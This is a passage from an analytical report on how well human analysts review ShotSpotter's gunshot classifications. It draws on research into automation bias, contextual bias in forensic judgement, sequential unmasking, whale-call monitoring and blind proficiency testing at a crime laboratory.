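Voice researchers have also tested people who see the software's score while they listen, which is closer to how ShotSpotter works. Basu and colleagues describe an experiment in which only one of ten listeners, all familiar with the software, made fewer errors than the software alone.

That is fairly typical. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with artificial intelligence. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. Both findings can be true because in many experiments the machine alone did better than the people alone, and the combination fell in between. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that people do better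 with its software than without it, even when the software alone would have given the customer more accurate results.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people and machines led to losses on average in tasks where people had to decide between options, which include classifying a sound. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better. The most relevant finding here is that the combination tended to beat both people and the machine when people were more accurate to begin with, but tended to fall short of the machine when the machine was more accurate.

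With two classes, an analyst who makes the final decision on every sound and ignores the machine's label is exactly as accurate as they would be alone. Some of ShotSpotter's staff may work roughly this way, since Ginger Ammon told the BBC that she doesn't look at the classification. In that case, Morrison's question is simply whether the analyst is more accurate than the software on the sounds that get through the filter.

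An analyst who is less accurate than the machine can still help, but only by overriding it selectively. In an invented example, the machine classifies 90 percent of sounds correctly, the analyst, listening alone, classifies 85 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 22 percent of sounds, and the machine is right in most of those cases.

| How they settle disagreements | Final accuracy |
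|---|---|
| The machine always decides | 90.0% |
| The analyst always decides | 85.0% |
| The analyst overrides in half of them, at random | 87.5% |
| The analyst overrides only when sure | 92.4% |

In the bottom row, the analyst feels sure in 60 percent of the disagreements in which the analyst is right and in 20 percent of those in which the analyst is wrong. This difference adds 2.4 points to the machine's accuracy. If the analyst felt sure equally often in both cases, accuracy would fall below the machine's. ShotSpotter could check for such a difference by testing analysts on known sounds and asking how sure they were.

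*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) proposes collecting a person's judgement and a machine's separately, accepting the answer if they agree, and otherwise having a second person decide. In the example, if the second analyst were also right 85 percent of the time, accuracy would rise to 95.2 percent, and the second analyst would listen to only 22 percent of the sounds. This is optimistic, because the disputed sounds are likely to be the difficult ones. If the second analyst got only 65 percent of those right, accuracy would be 90.8 percent, which would barely justify paying a second analyst.

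Medicine now has evidence on this from everyday work as well as from laboratories. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 105,000 women. In one half, software rated each mammogram for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the other half, two radiologists read each mammogram without the software. Screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and gave the radiologists 44 percent less reading to do. This is a strong result for adding software to radiologists' work, but ShotSpotter's customers need to know whether human reviewers improve on the software, and the trial had no group in which the software decided alone.

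### Undue trust in the machine

People who can see a machine's answer may lean on it too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to grade, each with a suggested grade that supposedly came from artificial intelligence. The researchers made sure the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

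| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was good. Experience made a difference only when the advice was bad, and even the most experienced radiologists then got fewer than half of the cases right. Their accuracy on the first ten mammograms therefore didn't show whether they could catch the machine's errors. ShotSpotter's agreement rate of more than 90 percent doesn't show whether its reviewers can do so either.

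The comparison with radiologists is limited because they had to choose among several grades, which made errors easier than when choosing between gunfire and something else. ShotSpotter's analysts also sometimes overrule the software, as in the Michael Williams case. The company already hides the software's confidence rating from analysts. Hiding its label too, until they had answered, would prevent the software from influencing their judgement at all, without adding listening time.

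### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one picture in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but people had got used to answering "no" and did so sooner.

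The opposite happens when targets are very common. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that people searching for a target present in 98 percent of pictures seldom missed it but raised more false alarms. This suggests that people adjust their threshold for reporting a target to the base rate, which according to signal detection theory is how to keep total errors low.

For analysts, the direction of the error would depend on what the software sends them. If it forwards mostly gunfire, they should tend to accept the occasional firecracker as gunfire, and on the Fourth of July, when most bangs are fireworks, they should tend to dismiss real shots. The size of the effect is harder to infer from searches of cluttered pictures, where people err partly because they stop looking too early. An analyst has one short recording and can hear all of it, but with a long queue on a holiday night, they might also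 stop replaying it too early or skip the waveform.

The effect also means that a test in which half of the recordings are gunshots could make analysts look much better at catching them than they are on a night when hardly any sound is a gunshot.

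## Experiments on contextual information and expert judgement

Contextual information is anything an analyst knows beyond the sound itself, such as the date, the label the machine assigned or what the police believe. It can improve a judgement or distort it. Psychologists have mostly looked for distortion, and they have studied fingerprint examiners more than other forensic experts.

### Old fingerprints with a misleading story

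After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI matched a fingerprint from the case to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield, and several other experts confirmed the match. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this mistake to mislead five examiners, who had an average of 17 years' experience. The five had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months but did not know when.

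For each examiner, the researchers took from the archives a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched. A colleague then handed each examiner their pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched, and asked for an opinion. The examiners had no time limit and were told to ignore the background and look only at the prints.

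One examiner still called the prints a match. Three now said that they definitely didn't match, and one could no longer tell.

It is striking that four of the five experienced examiners contradicted themselves about the same prints, but the sample is very small, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that proportion runs from 28 to 99 percent. There was also no control group that saw its old prints again without a story, so we don't know how many would have changed their minds after five years anyway. And the story more or less told the examiners the answer. Dror and colleagues acknowledge that the context was strong, but reply that even one susceptible expert in five would have serious implications for criminal justice. That is a fair defence of the study as proof that the effect can happen, but the study doesn't show how often it does.

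Milder contextual information had a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that fingerprint examiners in another early experiment changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of these changes may have been ordinary inconsistency, because examiners sometimes judge the same prints differently even without contextual information.

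### A DNA mixture from a rape case

Interpreting a sample that mixes the DNA of several people takes judgement, although DNA evidence has a better reputation than fingerprints. *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (Dror and Hampikian, 2011) used such a sample from a gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lesser sentence, and state law required the prosecution to corroborate his account. The original DNA analysts provided that corroboration by concluding that one of these men could not be excluded as a source of the DNA.

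The researchers gave the same data, without the contextual information about the case, to 17 analysts at one accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original analysts.

The disagreement among the 17 is a solid finding, because they followed the same guidelines and still gave three different answers. It is much less certain that the story influenced the original analysts. Analysts were not randomly assigned to hear it, so the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. They may also have reached the same conclusion without the story, as one of the 17 did. With so small a sample, the true share of analysts who would do so could be as high as 29 percent. The study also cannot show who was wrong, because it had no independent evidence of whose DNA was in the sample.

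### Words in unclear recordings

Several experiments on context used sound, although the sounds were speech. In *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2018) played 76 listeners one minute of a very poor covert recording from an Australian murder trial. The listeners, all native English speakers without hearing problems, first wrote down what they heard, without any hints. Fraser then asked 37 to listen for "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up because a few syllables vaguely suggested it. She asked the other 39 to listen for "At the start we made a pact", an inaccurate phrase from the police transcript that had been crucial to the guilty verdict.

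| Phrase | Wrote it down without a hint | Found it in the expected place when asked to look |
|---|---|---|
| "Adelaide bank account" | 1 of 76 | 37 of 37 |
| "At the start we made a pact" | 0 of 76 | 11 of 39 |

The suggestion evidently had more effect where the sound partly supported it. Before Fraser mentioned Adelaide, 19 people had already written "bank account" without the city. But the suggestion also affected a part of the recording where she hadn't placed the phrase. The share of listeners who heard "bank" there rose from 3 to 37 percent, apparently because they now thought the conversation was about banking. People became a little more sceptical when they had to write a transcript rather than just listen for a phrase. Of the 30 in the Adelaide group who attempted a second transcript, 24 wrote the full phrase.

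Another of these experiments used an emergency call from New Zealand. In 1994 David Bain phoned to report that he had found his family murdered. A court convicted him of the murders, but after years of appeals he won a retrial, held in 2009. A police officer digitising the call for the retrial thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard. The judges kept the four seconds from the jury, which acquitted Bain.

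Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, played this part of the call to 50 students three times, first without hints and then with two suggestions. Half the students got the officer's phrase first, and the other half got "I can't breathe", which fits the sound better. At the first hearing nobody heard the officer's phrase, and 38 percent heard no words at all. When the researchers suggested the officer's phrase, about half of each group accepted it. In the group that got it first, nearly all who accepted it were confident, and all but one changed their minds when they got the next suggestion.

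The students only had to say whether the caller "might have said" the phrase, so some may have been agreeing that it was possible without hearing it. The experiment also included no story about the case. In an earlier study, *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) revealed the evidence in the Bain case step by step to 190 people. Many kept hearing the officer's phrase even after they learned of evidence against it, and the phrase affected their verdict on the caller. The researchers thought the listeners' first impression of how the caller spoke mattered too.

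Other researchers have found similar effects with other recordings. The Conversation's *Don't believe your ears* describes a test of an "enhanced" recording from a film about JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old murdered in 1996. Without a transcript, none of 78 listeners heard the four phrases that viewers believed the enhancement had revealed, whichever version they listened to. *Contextual Biases in the Interpretation of Auditory Evidence* reports experiments in which a transcript or a legal setting was enough to make harmless, degraded recordings sound incriminating. A doctoral thesis, *Confirmation bias for degraded forensic audio evidence*, reports a similar effect on people who believed they were listening to wiretapped suspects.

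These results don't transfer directly to gunshots. People listening to unclear speech choose among thousands of possible words and are used to filling gaps by guessing, while an analyst mostly chooses between gunfire and a few other classes. The listeners were also mostly lay people. Still, the experiments make it doubtful that careful listening alone protects anyone from a suggestion, because Fraser's listeners could replay the recording as often as they wished.

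### Why ambiguity matters

Context should change a judgement most when the signal is ambiguous, and the experiments support this. In an earlier study by Dror's group, emotional stories made students more likely to judge that unclear fingerprints matched, but had very little effect when the prints clearly matched or clearly didn't.

Bayes' rule leads to the same expectation, because the odds after listening are the odds before listening multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sound. Suppose a remark from the police raises an analyst's odds of gunfire before listening from 1:1 to 3:1. If the sound is a thousand times more likely to come from a gunshot than from anything else, the remark raises the probability of gunfire from 99.90 to 99.97 percent, which makes no practical difference. If the sound fits a gunshot and a firecracker equally well, the same remark raises the probability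 from 50 to 75 percent. An analyst could therefore classify every obvious burst of gunfire correctly and still rely on context to classify single bangs.

Fraser and Kinoshita explain that listeners build words partly from the sound and partly from what they expect, but don't notice the role of expectation. They feel that they simply heard the word, so their confidence doesn't show whether they are right. Experts also overlook their own bias. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners, most of whom believed that they were immune to bias or could reduce it by willpower. The examiners saw bias more readily in other disciplines than in their own, and least readily in their own judgements.

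Context can also shift an examiner's decision threshold without changing their perception. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, a fingerprint examiner who has seen photographs of mutilated murder victims may unconsciously accept less similarity as a match. Searston, Tangen and Eva found a similar effect in one experiment, where people declared more matches when the crime was serious but their overall accuracy didn't change. In signal detection theory, this is a change in the threshold $c$ but not in sensitivity, $d'$. An analyst who reacted this way to a violent neighbourhood would publish more real gunshots but also more firecrackers mistaken for gunshots, and a test that reported only the share of correct answers might miss the change.

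### How well the findings hold up

Most published studies have found that contextual information affects expert judgement. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko covers 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced practitioners or trainees in 9 of the 11 studies that examined it, and knowledge of an earlier decision influenced them in all 4 that examined it. The last result is probably the most relevant to an analyst who can see a machine label. But a count of studies doesn't show how large the effects were, and journals may be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect.

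Curley, Munro and colleagues, in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, list the weaknesses of this research. Many samples were too small, and some researchers used statistical tests whose assumptions their data didn't meet. None of the studies in the systematic review explained how it randomly assigned participants to groups. Studies also differed in how much participants knew about the study's purpose, and an examiner who guesses that an experiment is about bias may behave differently from usual.

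Some experiments found that context had no effect, or not the expected one. Kerstholt and colleagues found that context made no difference when examiners judged whether a particular gun had fired a bullet, and they got the same result with shoe prints. In real firearms cases, they found that second examiners leaned further towards a match than first examiners, although they had expected the opposite because first examiners knew more about the case. In an experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim, context influenced novices more than fingerprint experts, and the novices made 46 errors while the experts made 4.

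Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave fingerprint examiners and students different amounts of case information. Neither hiding all the information nor removing only the irrelevant parts had any effect. The examiners did better than the students with fingerprints but no better with footwear marks, so their skill was specific to the material they had trained on. Context can have little influence on an easy comparison, so how far the lack of a context effect contradicts the earlier studies depends partly on how difficult the prints were.

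Context can change an expert's judgement, at least when the evidence is doubtful, but nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. Nearly two decades after the Madrid experiment, *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) describes the research as "still in its infancy".

### What an analyst may know

Whether information is relevant depends on what the expert has to decide. A doctor deciding whether a death from a single gunshot wound was suicide or homicide often can't tell from the wound alone. According to *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, context is often necessary for such rulings, although using it "can be perilous".

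An analyst could be deciding how much a recording sounds like a gunshot, or whether the police should go and look. Bayes' rule separates these two tasks. If $G$ stands for a gunshot, $O$ for any other source, $A$ for the audio and $I$ for the contextual information, then

$$\frac{P(G\mid A,I)}{P(O\mid A,I)} = \frac{P(A\mid G,I)}{P(A\mid O,I)} \times \frac{P(G\mid I)}{P(O\mid I)}.$$

The left side of the equation is the odds of gunfire given all the available information, which is what a dispatcher wants to know. The first factor on the right is the evidence in the recording, and the last is the odds before anybody listens, which come from the base rate. Information helps the analyst interpret a sound only if it changes the first factor.

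| What the analyst may know | Does it help to interpret the sound? | What else does it carry? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and pattern of sensors | Yes, it indicates how far the sound carried | Little |
| Distance and nearby buildings | Yes, they explain echoes and blurring | Little |
| Past shootings at the location | No | The local base rate |
| Time of year | Somewhat | The seasonal base rate |
| Machine label | Not much | The software's opinion of largely the same sound |
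| Casings or victims that police report later | No | Separate evidence that somebody fired a gun |
| What police believe or hope | No | Nothing beyond the evidence behind the belief |

The time of year affects both the base rate of gunfire and how strongly a sharp bang indicates it. In early July, most bangs that aren't gunshots are fireworks, which sound more like gunshots than helicopters do. A sharp bang is therefore weaker evidence of gunfire in July than in February, even before accounting for the lower base rate.

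The machine label may partly reflect the analysts' own earlier opinions, because the software learns from their decisions. The order of a computer's suggestions can also mislead experts. Curley and colleagues cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners worked through lists of possible matches from a computer search and made more false matches near the top of the list. Analysts stopped seeing the confidence rating in June 2022, and this form of automation bias is another reason to hide the label too.

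Later information from the police can help investigators, but it doesn't change what the recording contains. If an employee relabels a sound as gunfire because officers found a casing, the casing and the new label amount to one piece of evidence. This didn't happen with the override in the Michael Williams case, where the analyst relabelled the sound long before the police had a suspect. It may have happened in Rochester, where an officer asked the company to look for additional shots.

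### Why context can improve a dispatch decision

An analyst who ignores the date can make many more errors. Suppose that on the evening of July 4 the software forwards 100 gunshots and 2,000 fireworks. The earlier analyst, with a $d'$ of 2, uses a threshold of 1.32, which is best for an ordinary night. If the analyst knew that there were now 20 other sounds for every gunshot, a threshold of about 2.5 would produce the fewest errors.

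| Threshold | Gunshots published | Fireworks published | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on an ordinary night (1.32) | 75 | 187 | about 210 |
| Adjusted to the date (2.5) | 31 | 12 | about 80 |

The adjustment removes more than half of the errors without improving the analyst's hearing. Researchers who defend the use of context make the same point more generally. Curley and colleagues describe Whitman and Koppl's argument that an examiner who combines the evidence with prior beliefs may be acting rationally. Others point out that matches are more common than non-matches in real casework, so information that pushes examiners towards a match will often push them towards the right answer.

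The table also shows that the adjusted analyst misses 69 of the 100 shootings. A city that cares more about missed shootings than about wasted trips might prefer the unadjusted analyst. It seems more suitable for a police chief to make that choice in advance than for each analyst to make it alone during a shift.

Past gunfire at a location also helps estimate the base rate, but it is harder to use safely. If a street's record consists of earlier alerts rather than shootings that police confirmed, a few false alerts make the street look more dangerous than it is. An analyst who then accepts weaker evidence of gunfire there will publish more false alerts, which are also added to the record.

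Context can also help without influencing the judgement itself. Budowle and colleagues argue that it helps forensic examiners choose which samples to analyse first when there are too many. A review center could use location to decide which sound in a long queue an analyst hears next, then withhold it while the analyst listens.

### Counting the same information twice

Problems can arise when someone else uses the analyst's answer. Suppose that, before anyone considers the recording or the place, the odds of gunfire are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The audio doubles these odds and the location triples them. Using both multiplies the odds by 6, to 1.5 to 1, or 60 percent, which is correct if the two are independent.

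Now suppose that the analyst has already done this and reports the factor of 6 as expert evidence about the sound. A court that also knows about the neighbourhood multiplies by 3 again:

$$2 \times 3 \times 3 = 18.$$

The odds become 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 percent. The court has counted the location twice because it assumed the analyst had judged the sound alone, although both did their arithmetic correctly.

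Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, discusses the criminalist's paradox, in which contextual information makes an expert's result more reliable but less useful to the court. A fingerprint examiner who knows that the suspect has confessed may be right more often than one who doesn't. But jurors who hear about both the confession and the fingerprint will treat them as independent evidence and become too sure of guilt. The philosophical paper *The criminalist's paradox as a counterexample to the principle of total evidence* (2025) uses the paradox to argue against the principle that one should always consider all relevant information.

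Curley and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to giving experts context, take this objection seriously and cite the wrongful rape conviction of Josiah Sutton. The victim's identification of Sutton influenced the interpretation of a DNA mixture, and knowing the DNA result may have influenced her testimony. The jury wrongly thought the identification and the DNA result were independent evidence.

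With gunshot alerts, the double counting would be particularly hard to spot, because the analyst only clicks "gunfire" and gives no factor that a court could correct. With a $d'$ of 2 and a neutral threshold of 1, this answer is 5.3 times as likely for a gunshot as for another sound. If the location triples the odds of a gunshot and the analyst lowers the threshold accordingly, to 0.45, the analyst catches 94 percent of gunshots but also publishes 33 percent of other sounds. The answer "gunfire" is then only 2.9 times as likely for a gunshot as for another sound. A court, or a police officer deciding whether to stop somebody on a corner known for shootings, sees the same alert in both cases.

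Thompson has also modelled how different thresholds affect convictions. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* summarises his finding that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when irrelevant information leads examiners to accept even slightly weaker evidence.

Context can inform dispatch and still be kept out of expert evidence if the analyst judges only the sound and somebody else adds the base rate. A dispatcher could do that, or the software could apply a different cut-off on different dates. Either would need a graded answer from the analyst, such as "three times as likely to be a gunshot". ShotSpotter publishes only definite classifications, so neither would have a graded answer to combine with the base rate.

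### Sequential unmasking in under a minute

Sequential unmasking allows a forensic expert to use context while keeping a record of the judgement they made without it. Krane, a DNA specialist at Wright State University, and ten colleagues proposed the procedure in 2008. The expert examines the evidence from the crime scene and writes down a conclusion before seeing anything from the suspect. With DNA, this means deciding which doubtful peaks on a chart are real before learning which ones would incriminate the suspect. Because the first conclusion is recorded, others can see whether the expert changes it after seeing the suspect's profile.

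The procedure delays examiners' access to context but doesn't forbid it. That may be why its inventors include Inman, Rudin and Koppl, who have all argued that context can be useful to an examiner. Inman and Rudin argued that examiners who know nothing about a case may run the wrong tests.

A version for acoustic analysts could be very short:

1. The analyst hears the recording, sees the waveform, and picks one of five grades from "certainly not gunfire" to "certainly gunfire".
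2. The screen then shows the sensor pattern, and the analyst may change the grade.
3. The screen adds the machine label and the location, and the analyst makes the final decision.

The system would store all the answers. The two extra key presses might take a few seconds, which should fit within a minute if the audio arrives promptly. Sensor data come before the label because they are relevant to the sound itself. If the company found this too slow, it could keep only the first grade and the final decision.

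Some context would still get through, since an analyst who has just listened to fifty fireworks would know it was the Fourth of July. People who have committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it, and analysts in a hurry might click the first grade without much thought. An extra step would increase the time pressure that Geoffrey Morrison criticised. Krane and his colleagues designed the procedure for laboratory work without such a deadline, so a company would have to test it before relying on it.

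Recording a judgement before seeing contextual information would suit the company's forensic reports much better than its alerts, since the reports take an average of eight hours. An engineer could count the shots in a recording and write down the number before reading what the police think happened. In the Rochester case, a count from someone who didn't know the police were looking for another shot would have been far more convincing than the one the jury heard about.

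### An experiment on gunshot analysts

None of the experiments described above tested gunshot analysts, and Curley and colleagues mention no such experiment in their review. The evidence that context affects these analysts is indirect because it comes from people who judged fingerprints, DNA and speech. The size of any effect on gunshot alerts is unknown.

ShotSpotter could fairly easily measure how much a machine label influences its analysts, because the experiment doesn't require knowing what made each sound. The company could take doubtful recordings from its archive and play each one twice to the same analyst, some months apart. For a randomly chosen half of the recordings, the analyst would see a machine label at the second hearing that contradicts their first answer. The other half would have no label at either hearing, to show how often analysts change their answers anyway. If analysts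 normally change 5 percent of their answers and a contradictory label raises that to 10 percent, about 435 recordings in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference.

The company may already have some of the data it needs. It could compare how often analysts agreed with the software in the months before and after June 2022, when the rating disappeared from the screen, particularly on sounds the software classified with high confidence. If agreement on those sounds fell, and neither the software nor the mix of sounds had changed much, the rating had probably been influencing the analysts.

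## Review work in which people are tested with known cases

Some organisations have published measurements of how accurately their staff review uncertain evidence. The closest match to gunshot review is acoustic whale monitoring, in which software detects possible whale calls and an analyst decides whether whales are present.

### Whale alerts

Researchers at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts built a system that warns the Coast Guard and others when whales are nearby. Much of the work focuses on the North Atlantic right whale, which is so rare that a single death from a ship collision matters to the species. *Persistent near real-time passive acoustic monitoring for baleen whales* (Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the system on a moored buoy and tests its accuracy.

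An underwater microphone picks up the calls. Software turns each one into a "pitch track", a line that shows how the pitch changes over time, and compares it with a library of known calls. Every two hours the buoy sends a selection of these tracks ashore by satellite. Once a day, an analyst reviews them and scores each of four species as "detected", "possibly detected" or "not detected" for each 15-minute period. The analyst can't listen to the calls, because the audio stays in the instrument until a ship recovers it.

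The analysts' decisions and reasons are public. On December 12, 2025, for example, one analyst scored a right whale as "possibly detected" because the pitch track was "slightly jagged", and noted that the archived audio was worth checking (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, 2025).

After recovering the first buoy, the researchers checked the live decisions against its recordings. An analyst listened to the recordings and studied spectrograms (pictures of the sound) for 4,606 of the periods that had received a live score between March and August 2015. The researchers treated the analyst's scores as the truth. Baumgartner, Bonnell and colleagues repeated the test with 5,421 periods from an underwater glider, a small unmanned vehicle that carried the same instrument (*Slocum Gliders Provide Accurate Near Real-Time Estimates of Baleen Whale Presence*, 2020).

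| Whale | Wrong "detected" scores, buoy | Wrong "detected" scores, glider | Periods missed, buoy | Periods missed, glider | Days missed, buoy | Days missed, glider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 of 87 | 0 of 36 | 42% | 47% | 27% | 18% |
| Humpback | 0 of 192 | 2 of 1,148 | 61% | 34% | 37% | 17% |
| Sei | 0 of 63 | 1 of 433 | 67% | 59% | 42% | 22% |
| Fin | 1 of 1,037 | 1 of 387 | 27% | 64% | 12% | 24% |

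Across the two tests, 5 of 3,383 "detected" scores were wrong when checked against the recordings. The researchers call this share the false detection rate. It equals one minus precision and differs from the false-alarm rate as defined for gunshots. There were many more misses. Whales call repeatedly, so an analyst who misses them in one period may still catch them later the same day. A gunman may fire only once, so missed periods are a better comparison for gunshot review than missed days.

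Most of the misses weren't the analyst's fault. The buoy was limited to sending 8 kilobytes of detailed data an hour to save money, and in two-thirds of the missed right whale periods, whales called after it had reached that limit. Faint calls and other noise also produced poor pitch tracks or none. The analyst simply chose the wrong score in 1.5 percent of the missed right whale periods and 3.5 percent of the missed fin whale periods.

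### The price of caution

Under the protocol, the analyst could score "detected" only on convincing evidence, because a false alert can halt construction work or a naval exercise. Baumgartner and colleagues call this a policy decision and say that somebody who cared more about protecting whales could reasonably choose the opposite. The caution left many periods with real calls in a middle category, "possibly detected". The analyst gave that score for right whales to 73 periods from the buoy. The recordings showed that 64 of these contained right whale calls and 5 didn't, while 4 remained doubtful.

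| Which scores count as an alert | Periods with right whales that produce an alert | Alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Detected" only | 87 of 213 (41%) | 0 of 87 |
| "Detected" and "possibly detected" | 151 of 213 (71%) | 5 of 156 (3%) |

(These figures leave out periods that were still doubtful after somebody had listened to them. The first row gives 41 percent and not 58, because the published miss rate of 42 percent excludes every "possibly detected" period.)

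A user who accepted a few false alerts could therefore have detected many more whales, and the middle category, "possibly detected," made that choice possible. ShotSpotter's instructions discourage the answer "probable gunfire," so its customers don't have this choice. The meaning of "possibly detected" wasn't stable, though. On the glider, only 31 percent of the right whale periods with that label contained clear calls.

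### The recordings as a standard

The recordings are an imperfect standard, mainly because the same person, Julianne Bonnell, reviewed the pitch tracks live and later reviewed the audio. Humpback whales sometimes make a rising call very similar to the right whale's. If she mistook such a call for a right whale's on the screen, she might well have made the same mistake when she listened to it. The comparison would then have counted her first answer as correct, so the very low number of false detections is partly a measure of how consistent she was.

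The zero error rate for right whales is also imprecise. With no errors in 87 decisions, the true error rate could still be about 4 percent. The 87 periods fell on only 19 days, and neighbouring periods probably contained the same whales, so the uncertainty is greater than that figure suggests.

Two other checks didn't depend on the buoy's own recordings. Observers in aircraft searched the area on 36 days. They saw right whales within 40 kilometres of the buoy on 14 days, and on 13 of those the buoy had detected right whales in the previous 48 hours. It had also detected them in the 48 hours before 3 of the 22 days when the observers saw none. Humpback sightings had no association with the buoy's detections, perhaps because the analyst identified humpbacks by their song, which only males produce.

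For the other check, described in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Detection Range of a Moored Whale Detection Buoy*, Baumgartner and Lin (2019) placed twelve additional underwater microphones near the buoy in 2017 and used them to locate the sources of 208 right whale calls. The buoy system missed 55.5 percent of these calls. Human scoring errors accounted for 1 percent of the 208, or about two calls, and absent or poor pitch tracks accounted for 43.5 percent. The analyst had considered some of the poor tracks possible but not convincing, so a less cautious analyst would have caught more calls. People also found the calls in the additional recordings by eye and ear, but they had better equipment and didn't rely on the buoy's pitch tracks.

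### Did the whale analysts agree, and did they help?

Baumgartner and colleagues had the experienced analyst and two novices, who had just learned to read pitch tracks, score the same 714 periods from another glider. All three scored the periods again a year later without seeing their first answers. The novices agreed with the analyst on 98 percent of periods for fin whales, about 98 percent for sei whales and 83 to 84 percent for humpbacks. In the second round, she repeated 94 percent of her humpback scores, and the novices repeated 87 and 91 percent of theirs.

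These figures are useful, but some overstate the analysts' skill. The experienced analyst scored fin whales as "not detected" in 688 of the 714 periods, so someone who always gave that answer without looking would have agreed with her on 96 percent. She detected no right whales, so for that species the agreement would have been 100 percent. The humpback figures are the most informative because those whales were often present.

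The researchers also compared human review with an earlier automatic method, which had used the number of classified calls to decide whether a species was present:

| Whale | Wrong detections, software alone | Wrong detections, human review | Periods missed, software alone | Periods missed, human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4% | 0% | 26% | 47% |
| Humpback | 23% | 0.2% | 62% | 34% |
| Fin | 0% | 0.3% | 27% | 64% |

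The analyst clearly improved the results for humpbacks and apparently made them worse for fin whales. For right whales, the analyst removed the false detections but missed more periods. Geoffrey Morrison wanted this kind of comparison for ShotSpotter, but this one is weak because the two methods processed data from different places and seasons. Running the automatic method on the newer recordings would have been much more convincing.

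The same group also reported that a version on a surface vehicle greatly underestimated how often three species were present, and concluded that it wasn't suitable for scientific or management use with those species (Baumgartner, Ball and colleagues, 2021, *Near real-time detection of low-frequency baleen whale calls*).

Going back to the recordings would work less well for gunshots, because ShotSpotter's analysts already listen to the audio. The testers need to know whether a sound was a gunshot before anybody listens to it.

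### Blind tests at a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has given its staff such tests since September 2015. It began with blood samples and added firearms and drugs that December. The center announced that staff in three of its nine disciplines then no longer knew whether a case was real or a test (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

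*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory creates a test case. A separate quality division names an invented suspect using a fake name generator, chooses an address from an online map, and obtains a real police incident number. For a drunk-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol concentration, removes the vendor's label, and seals the tubes in an ordinary police kit. For fingerprints, staff volunteers leave their own prints, which the local police database holds under invented names. The evidence then goes through the police property room like any other evidence, and the request for analysis carries a real officer's name.

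The laboratory submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018 and completed 901. Analysts reported recognising 51 as tests, about 5 percent of those submitted. They may have recognised others without saying so, but even if the true share was two or three times as high, most of the tests remained blind.

Knowing that they are being tested appears to affect people's accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on announced ones. ShotSpotter's certification course, which has a pass mark of 99 percent, is an announced test as far as anyone outside the company knows.

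The firearms results also show that measured error rates depend heavily on the rules for counting errors. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 cases in which examiners judged whether the same gun had fired different bullets or cartridge cases. They could answer yes, no or inconclusive.

| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
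| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |

Nobody gave a wrong definite answer. But when the guns were different, the examiners said so in only about a quarter of the comparisons. (The researchers put the inconclusive share at 40.3 percent overall. That figure includes 29 items that weren't fit for comparison, and without them it is 42.5 percent.)

The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive answer as an error, because it deliberately submitted some damaged or poorly marked items and an examiner shouldn't guess. That is reasonable for a laboratory, but it leaves the error rate less certain. With no false matches in 143 comparisons, the true rate could be as high as 2.6 percent. If only the 37 definite answers count, it could be above 9 percent. Two examiners also reached each result jointly, so the results don't show how often one examiner working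 alone would have been wrong. An analyst who has to choose between gunfire and something else can't answer "inconclusive", and would presumably make some errors that counted on the same kind of test.

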